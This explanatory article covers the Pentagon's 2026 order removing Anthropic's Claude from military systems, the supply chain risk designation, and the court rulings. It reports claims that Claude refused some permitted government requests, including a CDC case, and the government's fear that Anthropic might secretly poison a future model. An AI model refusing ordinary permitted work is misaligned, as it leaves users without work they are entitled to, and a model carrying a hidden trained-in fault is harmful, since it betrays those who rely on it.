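# The Pentagon's March 2026 order to remove Anthropic's AI from military systems

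## How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

In early March 2026 Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer of the US Department of Defense, ordered the military to remove all products of the AI company Anthropic from its systems within 180 days. The order also covered contractors' work for the military. Shortly before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases over the risk of sabotage. Both decisions arose from a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

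Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. A federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that the government had acted illegally. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel finding that Hegseth had made under a second law. That case is still open. Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

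"The Pentagon" is the usual shorthand for the Department of Defense, which Congress gave that name in 1949. Since an executive order of September 5, 2025, the department has also called itself the Department of War, the name used in the lawsuits and most of the official papers.

Much of what is publicly known about the negotiations comes from emails and sworn declarations in the California case. Judge Rita Lin set them out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic and sharply criticized the government, but her account of events relies on facts that neither side disputed, except where she noted otherwise.

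### Claude on classified networks

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous datasets and uses them to answer questions, write text and code, and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. American defence and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024. Anthropic reached their secret networks mainly through companies that were already on them. In November 2024 it joined with Palantir, a data-analysis firm with a large government business, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude would run on a Palantir system hosted by Amazon and accredited at Impact Level 6, which allows it to hold information classified up to "secret", one step below top secret. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform, later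 began using Claude to sort and summarise intelligence.

Anthropic also built a separate line of models for these customers, Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used through partners' platforms since March 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these models refuse less often than ordinary Claude when given classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are stronger in the languages and cybersecurity data that matter to such agencies. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly, though Lin found no sign that the agency had suspected malice or been unhappy with the fix.

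The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets firms for classified work, granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, certified Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified work. The contract terms that later caused the break were in force throughout. Lin found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk in Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

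The largest direct contract came in July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for military, intelligence and administrative work (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype agreement. The company agreed to identify with the Pentagon where its models could help most, to build prototypes fine-tuned on military data, to work with defence experts on how adversaries might misuse AI, and to exchange performance data and feedback from the field.

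### The two restrictions

A usage policy is the part of a developer's contract terms that lists what customers may not do with its models. The policy for Claude Gov bound the Pentagon only by contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the models, so the company might never have learned of a breach.

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones. By January 2026 they permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. From the start, they had prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, usually spoke of "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", by which he meant weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. The prohibitions did not cover partly autonomous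 weapons, like those both armies use in Ukraine, or lawful spying on foreigners.

His reasons for the two differed. On surveillance, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Any one of these records reveals little about a person, but a capable model can automatically combine them into a picture of someone's whole life, and do this for very large numbers of people. Amodei held that any such surveillance that is legal is so only because lawmakers have not caught up with AI. In the emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic added a more technical concern, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended.

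Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about reliability. He granted that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that present models make too many mistakes, that these mistakes would endanger soldiers and civilians, and that nobody has yet built the oversight that could replace a trained soldier's judgment. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable and that it had not accepted. Better models could eventually resolve this objection, but they would make the concern about surveillance more serious.

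Pentagon officials replied that the law already governs how the military fights and gathers intelligence, and that a supplier should not add its own restrictions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief negotiator, complained that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Without such terms, AI in weapons would have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, according to Defense One (2026).

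This answer doesn't address Amodei's complaint about surveillance, which was that the law permits too much. It is stronger as an argument about who should decide. If the rules on buying personal data are too loose, Congress can tighten them for every agency and vendor, whereas a contract term binds only one customer of one company and lapses when that customer switches vendors. Anthropic replied that it claimed no such authority over the military, that it was declining to sell a product for two uses, and that the Pentagon could buy from another company.

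### The negotiations

Anthropic's usage terms became a point of dispute in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that offers commercial AI models to the Pentagon's roughly three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all of its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two.

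Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails with draft contract language. The emails that Lin quoted are mostly courteous. On January 15, Amodei set out his proposed guardrails in detail and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He offered more than once to help the military move off Claude if it wanted a different vendor.

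Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. He described this as a demand for an approval role in the military's chain of decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy itself. Both descriptions may fit the same conversation. Allowing exceptions makes a ban less strict, but if only the vendor can grant them, an officer who needs one urgently depends on the vendor responding in time.

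On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leadership, he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The rest of the memorandum is mainly about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he told his staff to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't quite do what their makers intend. After this, Michael had little room to exempt Anthropic, because the same clause was due to go to all its competitors.

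The military's use of Claude in the Venezuela raid early in the year then added to the suspicion. Someone at Anthropic raised the subject with Palantir. According to Fortune (2026), a Palantir executive took this as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concerns to any industry partner outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The court record does not establish what the Anthropic employee was asking about, but it shows that Amodei told the Pentagon, before Hegseth took any action, that the company did not object to the use of its tools in the raid.

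By then Anthropic and the administration had been at odds for more than a year over other matters. Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had called Donald Trump a "feudal warlord". Anthropic lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, hired several Biden administration officials, and criticised Trump's policy on chip exports. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would favour it, and people close to Sacks had looked into whether Claude was "woke AI". Hegseth used the same phrase in January 2026. This history helps to explain why a dispute over two clauses moved so quickly from email to social media, though how far it drove the designation was one of the questions before the courts.

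### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, also attended, and the government did not contest her description of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. By Heck's account, Hegseth never said that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company's AI* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, described Anthropic as the last of its peers not to supply the military's new internal network.

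He ended by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

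Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Either threat put pressure on Anthropic to comply, but the two are much harder to reconcile as judgments about Claude. Lin later counted the second as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage. *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company was not walking away from negotiations. Anthropic also promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier.

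At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social, his social media platform, that Anthropic was a "radical left, woke company" trying to dictate how the military fights. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

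A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said he was directing the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. He also went much further than the President had, writing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Taken literally, this would have forced a company that sold boots to the army to stop using Claude in its accounts department. But Anthropic was to continue serving the Pentagon itself for up to six months.

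Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) came out the same day. The company said it would go to court, that to the best of its knowledge the two restrictions had not affected a single government mission, and that no administration had publicly applied the label to an American company before. It also told customers that Hegseth had no legal power to restrict their business outside Pentagon contracts. Civilian agencies were already acting on Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform that day, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use of them.

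Also on February 27, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Within hours Amodei wrote an angry message to his staff, calling the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" and saying the administration disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The message leaked on March 4, and Amodei apologised for its tone the next day. Government lawyers later used it as evidence that the Pentagon could not trust the company. The timing weakens their argument, since nothing in the record suggests that Hegseth knew of the message when he signed the designation.

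### The designation

The formal steps took two days. On March 2 Michael completed a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic had grown from a manageable contract problem into "an unacceptable national security threat" during the negotiations. He cited its terms of service, the approval role he believed it had asked for, its conduct in the press and its questions about Claude's use in an operation. He also described ways the company might tamper with its models.

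Hegseth signed the designation on March 3 under two laws. One was section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns the military's national security systems. The other was section 4713 of title 41, a newer law with a broader definition of the risk, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Only the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a decision under section 4713, so Anthropic had to sue twice. The company received both notices together on March 4, according to the petition it filed five days later (Anthropic, 2026).

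The letter under section 3252 was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers on March 5 that the letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that contractors could keep using Claude for everything else. He also said that talks over the previous several days had been productive. Michael seems to have thought so too. On the morning of March 4, with the designation already signed, he sent Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

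## What the memo orders

Within two days of Michael's hopeful email, Kirsten Davies signed the memo ordering the removal of Anthropic's products from the military's computers. The memo carried out a designation that, according to Lin's ruling, Davies's office and the under secretary in charge of acquisition had jointly recommended to Hegseth.

The memo is two pages long, according to The Hill's *Military commanders given deadline to remove Anthropic products from systems* (2026). General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), a notice the drone maker sent to its suppliers in April, gives the memo's title as "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems". It lists the addressees as senior Pentagon leaders, the heads of the combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run military operations) and the directors of the department's agencies and field activities.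 Davies issued a second, nearly identical memo in April that left out the phrase "an unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The General Atomics notice contains almost the same phrase, so it was probably describing the March memo.

CBS News first reported the memo in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A senior Pentagon official confirmed to CBS, and later to The Hill, that it was genuine. The Pentagon also confirmed the memo to Reuters but would not comment further (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Government lawyers have since put it in the record of the California case, which leaves no real doubt that it is genuine.

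Sources disagree on the memo's date. CBS, Reuters and The Hill gave Friday, March 6, as did the D.C. Circuit in its September opinion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin wrote that Davies sent the memo on March 5. March 6 has more support, including from reporters who saw the document. The difference shifts the deadline by one day and otherwise matters little. Senior leaders received the memo on Monday, March 9, the day Anthropic filed its two lawsuits.

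### What had to go, and why

Davies ordered every part of the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks". That includes ordinary office computers as well as weapons and intelligence systems. She also ordered officials to take the products off lists and markets the Pentagon uses to buy technology, which would make it harder for an office to buy Claude again.

The ban also covered the companies that supply the military, which the Pentagon calls the defence industrial base. They had to stop using Anthropic's products on all their Pentagon contracts, but not in the rest of their business. Davies wanted the ban written "into all current and future contracts".

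Even "all products" is hard to apply. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, told Alper that contractors may struggle to ensure their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic. Anyone can copy such code, and programmers often build it into other software, so a contractor could be using Anthropic's work without buying anything from the company.

Davies gave a brief justification, writing that Anthropic's AI "presents an unacceptable supply chain risk" in all Pentagon systems and networks. She warned that adversaries "can exploit vulnerabilities" in the Pentagon's daily operations, which could pose "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", meaning members of the armed forces.

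Michael worried that Anthropic itself might tamper with Claude, whereas Davies wrote of adversaries exploiting weaknesses, a danger with almost any software. She may have counted Anthropic among the adversaries, but her warning does not explain why Claude had to be removed while competing models could stay. The government later conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings its users cannot inspect. Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in Michael's four pages, so the justification for the removal memo depends on his argument.

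The warning also seems somewhat inconsistent with the time Davies allowed. People familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that it was then being used in the war on Iran. Davies let units keep it for up to 180 days. A commander might sensibly accept a small chance of disaster for a few months to keep a working tool in wartime, but "unacceptable" suggests a risk that shouldn't be tolerated even temporarily.

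The remaining instructions concern how the removal was to work:

- Units had to remove the products "as soon as practical", and in any event within 180 days, a period that the April memo later restarted.
- Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative.
- Officials had to give priority to systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence.
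- Contracting officers, who manage the Pentagon's contracts, had 30 days to notify contractors, and contractors had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline.

### The memo and the three measures before it

News reports often conflated the memo with Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the designation. The Hill, for example, reported that the designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's products. That is roughly what Hegseth announced on X, but the legal finding he signed four days later was much narrower.

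| Measure | Author and date | Reach | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Donald Trump, February 27 | All use of Anthropic's technology by every federal agency | Cites no statute; issued as a presidential directive |
| Hegseth's post | Pete Hegseth, February 27 | All commercial activity with Anthropic by any company that does business with the military | Cites no statute |
| The designation | Pete Hegseth, March 3 | Anthropic's role as a supplier or subcontractor in Pentagon purchases | Sections 3252 and 4713 |
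| The removal memo | Kirsten Davies, March 6 (March 5 in Lin's ruling) | All Pentagon systems and networks, and contractors' work for the Pentagon | Carries out the designation |

Hegseth's post had the weakest legal basis of the four. Lin called its ban on contractors a "secondary boycott" because it pressured Anthropic through companies that did business with it, and held that Hegseth had no statutory authority for it. Government lawyers did not defend the ban's full breadth. They acknowledged in court that the designation does not stop contractors from using Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's advice to contractors.

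The designation allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic from purchases but did not require anyone to delete software. The D.C. Circuit explained that under section 4713, once the head of an agency has made the required finding, the agency may refuse contracts with a supplier and forbid its contractors to use that supplier as a subcontractor. The law can apply across the government, but Hegseth used it only for Pentagon contracts. His finding under section 3252 was narrower still, covering only purchases involving national security systems, which are government information systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command or weapons.

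Reports also disagree about when the designation happened. Hegseth signed it on March 3. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that a senior defence official told reporters two days later that the company had been notified. CBS and The Hill seem to have counted from that announcement when they wrote that the removal memo came a day after the designation. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company did not receive the section 4713 determination, the formal finding behind the removal instructions, until March 19. The Pentagon's leaders had those instructions ten days earlier.

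Lin grouped the removal memo with the papers "memorializing and operationalizing" the designation. But Davies went further than section 3252 by ordering Claude off every Pentagon system, not just national security systems. This is easy to defend for the Pentagon's own computers, because a customer can stop using a product without declaring it dangerous, and both Lin and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. The instructions about contractors depend more on the designation, because they restrict what other companies may use to do their work.

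Davies could give orders to Pentagon staff, but she had less direct control over contractors. Their duties come mainly from their contracts, so she told officials to write the ban into those contracts. General Atomics asked its suppliers to review the memo and take any steps needed to comply, but said its notice did not authorise them to depart from the terms of their existing orders.

### One office under all four

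Suppose an Air Force maintenance office uses Claude to summarise repair reports. It gets the model through a cloud company that also sells Claude to hospitals and uses it to write software.

Trump's post would require the office to stop using Claude. The Pentagon had a six-month phase-out, so the office would have until late August. The post was addressed to federal agencies and would not affect the cloud company's sales to hospitals.

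Hegseth's post, read literally, would restrict the cloud company much more. As a military contractor, it would have to end all business with Anthropic at once, including the hospital sales, its engineers' use of Claude, and any rental of computing power to Anthropic. Some real cloud companies are also shareholders. According to Anthropic's brief, Amazon's cloud arm and Google each owned at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock.

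The same post also contradicts itself when applied to this office. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, but he had just forbidden the contractor that supplies the office with Claude to deal with Anthropic. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction when it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

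The effect of the designation depends on which law applies. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, so it probably would not apply to a tool for summarising repair reports, but it probably would if the office used Claude to plan air strikes. Section 4713 is not limited to those systems, and the Pentagon could use it to stop the cloud company from supplying Claude under its Air Force contract. Under either law, the company could keep selling to hospitals. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft took a similar view in early March, saying after its lawyers studied the designation that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

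Under the removal memo, the office would have to take Claude off its system by September 2 at the latest, whether or not the system involved national security. A contracting officer would notify the cloud company by early April, and the company would have to certify by September 2 that it no longer used Claude on Pentagon work. Its engineers could still use Claude on software for hospitals but not on software for the Air Force. If both customers used the same code, the permitted work would be hard to separate from the prohibited work.

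The office could seek an exemption through the Air Force to keep using Claude. It would have to submit a plan for managing the risk and show that the work was mission-critical and that nothing else could do it. That would be hard to show for summaries of repair reports.

In practice, the office might have waited some time to hear from its own service. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force did not issue its order to carry out the removal until May 21, in a memorandum of less than a page. By then, 76 of the original 180 days had passed.

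## What "supply chain risk" means in law

The two laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic define "supply chain risk" differently, which largely explains why the company won in California and lost in Washington.

### The two definitions

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 for the military and section 4713 in 2018 for the whole government. The table draws on the texts quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and by the D.C. Circuit in its *Anthropic* opinion.

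| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what | The design, manufacture, distribution, operation or maintenance of a national security system | The same stages, plus disposal and retirement, of a wide range of information technology |
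| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the kinds of purchasing action the agency may take |
| Notice to the supplier | None in advance | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless the need is urgent |
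| Court review | An ordinary federal lawsuit | Only a petition to the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Both definitions require someone to do something to the product "so as to" cause one of the listed effects. Hiding a faulty circuit in a guidance chip so that a missile will miss meets both definitions. Soldering the chip badly through carelessness probably meets neither, because "so as to" suggests a purpose.

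The wording is so similar that Congress seems to have used the older definition as a template. It replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and it added the extraction of data. These changes matter a great deal for Anthropic. "Subvert" implies working against something, while "manipulate" can also describe ordinary operation, as when a crane operator manipulates the controls.

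Section 3252 also covers a narrower range of products. It applies to national security systems, and defence purchasing rules extend it to items bought for those systems if tampering with the item could endanger the system. The rules exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. Section 3252 would therefore be hard to apply to an engineer's use of Claude to tidy up meeting notes, even if the engineer's employer had a contract for a weapon.

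### What Congress feared

In 2010 the military was buying computers and components from factories all over the world, and a Senate report warned that suppliers could introduce "counterfeit or malicious code" into critical networks. In its 2012 instructions for the new power, the Pentagon described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". Judge Rita Lin thought section 3252 gives suppliers no advance notice because most of the expected targets were foreign and had no right to due process under the US Constitution.

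Two other cases were recent when Congress passed the 2018 Act. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find and remove products from Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and officials feared that Russian intelligence could use that access with or without Kaspersky's cooperation. Kaspersky denied helping any government spy. Congress extended the ban to the whole government that December. In August 2018 it also barred agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

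The government excluded Kaspersky through a cybersecurity directive and then a special statute, and Huawei through another special statute. Neither ban used section 3252 or section 4713. The 2018 Act gave agencies a standing power to deal with such suppliers, so that Congress would not have to pass a new law for each company.

Both sides of the Anthropic dispute can cite these cases. In each, the danger came from a foreign government with influence over the supplier, and nobody has alleged that Anthropic is under such influence. But neither ban depended on proof that the company had sabotaged anything. The government excludes a supplier because of what might happen, so Anthropic's clean record doesn't settle the dispute.

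From August 2020, the Huawei law stopped agencies from contracting with companies that used Huawei equipment in important parts of their own systems, even if they used it only for work unrelated to the government. The rule in Hegseth's post on X was similarly broad but was not based on any such statute.

The 2018 Act created two routes to exclusion. An interagency council can recommend orders that cover many agencies, or the head of one agency can act alone under section 4713. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first published order under the council's part of the Act in September 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* called section 4713 "rarely used", and Lawfare, a publication on national security law, used the same words about the power Hegseth had invoked. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what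 it discloses about an exclusion, so the Pentagon may have used that section before without the public learning of it.

### Judge Lin's reading of section 3252

Michael's memo of March 2 argued that Anthropic was "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms" in its contracts to give itself "an operational veto", and that this met the definition in section 3252. On this view, the contract terms were themselves the supply chain risk, and the Pentagon did not need to predict that Anthropic would do anything else.

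Lin rejected this in her ruling of August 27, 2026. She read section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had told the Pentagon what it would not allow and why. It had also offered to help the military move to another supplier, which made sabotage seem unlikely.

In court, government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic's hostile statements to the press and its questions about the use of Claude in Venezuela raised the risk that it would turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. They said it might "poison" a future version of Claude by secretly training a fault into it. If the Pentagon had good reason to expect this, Anthropic would be a supply chain risk even on Lin's reading. In this argument, the contract restriction is only evidence of what Anthropic might do later.

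Lin found that the evidence did not support the prediction. She wrote that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip something harmful into an update. Anthropic differed from the others in that it had asked questions and publicly defended its refusal. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary just because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms", even if the Pentagon trusts it less as a result. If distrust were enough, the Secretary could avoid the usual protections for contractors facing debarment, the formal process for barring a company from government work.

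The government also argued that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about supply chain risk because they fall within its expertise. Lin answered that even "maximum deference" would not help the government, because nobody had given a reason to suspect Anthropic of planning a covert act.

Lin's emphasis on secrecy fits the history of the law, but the word "covert" does not appear in the definition. If a supplier announced during a war that it was switching off the Army's radar network to help the enemy, most people would call that sabotage, and it would be strange if section 3252 did not cover it because the supplier had announced it. Lin did not have to decide such a case because she found it undisputed that Anthropic could not shut off a deployed model. The safest reading of her ruling is that bargaining openly over a product's permitted uses is not sabotage or subversion.

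### The steps Hegseth skipped

Lin also ruled against the section 3252 designation on separate, procedural grounds. The statute and the Pentagon's own regulations require certain steps before an exclusion, and the government conceded that it had made procedural errors.

Most importantly, the Secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell the relevant congressional committees which ones he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that stated the required conclusion but did not discuss alternatives. Lin found no such discussion elsewhere in the record and inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without doing the thinking behind it.

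The regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over risk assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025, but Lin noted that the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. An intelligence official might have reached the same conclusion, but an assessment by someone outside the negotiations would have tested whether Anthropic was dangerous or just hard to negotiate with.

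The government argued that these errors were harmless because they had not affected the result. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, and that nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation. She also held that the designation was arbitrary, partly because of its speed. Michael finished his assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. In a Supreme Court case that the government cited in its defence, the agency had taken six weeks to reconsider a decision.

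The government's argument about subcontracting was stronger than Lin acknowledged. Its lawyers said that ordinary purchasing rules would let the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic directly but would not adequately deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a real concern because much of the military's use of Claude came through other companies. Lin answered that Michael's memo had never mentioned it, and that the ordinary rules generally prohibit contractors from giving a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might well include the standard version of Claude, and they apply only after the government has taken formal action against the company. Still, the Secretary was supposed to weigh such problems before the designation, and there is no sign in the record that he did.

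### The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713

The question was less settled under the newer law. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It said that what counts as a supply chain risk under section 4713 was among the "novel and difficult questions" it would have to answer, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic argued that the definition required ill intent because Congress had meant to guard against hostile states and other bad actors.

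Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed on September 25, relying on the ordinary meaning of two verbs. They held that to "manipulate" something is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and that to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning involves malice or secrecy, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association.

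Under those meanings, Anthropic controls how the product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and it does so to withhold some of the product's functions. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny reported.

Lin had treated the usage policy as a written promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas considered it together with restrictions built into Claude itself, which he said had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". He also described the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, a set of general principles used in training, such as weighing helpfulness against harm. General principles may lead a model to refuse requests that nobody has listed as forbidden, which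 gives the Pentagon a better reason to worry about its reliability than the contract's two precise restrictions do on their own.

Finally, he said the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Lin had inferred much less from the incident because Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

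The best practical argument for the majority is that a commander may not care why software won't carry out an order. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, made a version of this argument about Lin's ruling a month earlier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a critical AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer had also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

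But openness makes a practical difference, because if a supplier says in advance that its model will not guide autonomous weapons, the military can buy another model for that purpose. Sabotage is so dangerous because the military cannot plan around a fault it doesn't know about. Thayer's argument is therefore stronger for unpredictable refusals than for the two restrictions, which the Pentagon had known about throughout.

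The majority also accepted Hegseth's handling of the required findings. It held that he could make "a clean break" with Anthropic because the alternative was a slow and expensive inquiry into every use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. This reasoning addresses the subcontractor problem more directly than anything in Michael's memo. It also makes the requirement to consider less intrusive measures easy to satisfy, because a complete ban is nearly always simpler to run than a partial one.

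Section 4713 normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision. Hegseth skipped this by claiming an urgent need. The judges held that any mistake in doing so was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, considered the company's response and refused on June 3 to change the decision. Anthropic therefore could no longer show that the missing notice had hurt it. A chance to respond afterward is weaker protection than one beforehand, since by June Hegseth was being asked to reverse himself in the middle of a lawsuit. Still, Anthropic did get to respond under section 4713, whereas nobody ever completed the steps that Lin found missing under section 3252.

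### Judge Henderson's dissent

Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third judge, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" when the court heard the case in May. Her dissent dealt only with the meaning of section 4713. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), she concluded that the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not address Anthropic's free speech claim. The Clearinghouse's summary of the *Anthropic* case wrongly states that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

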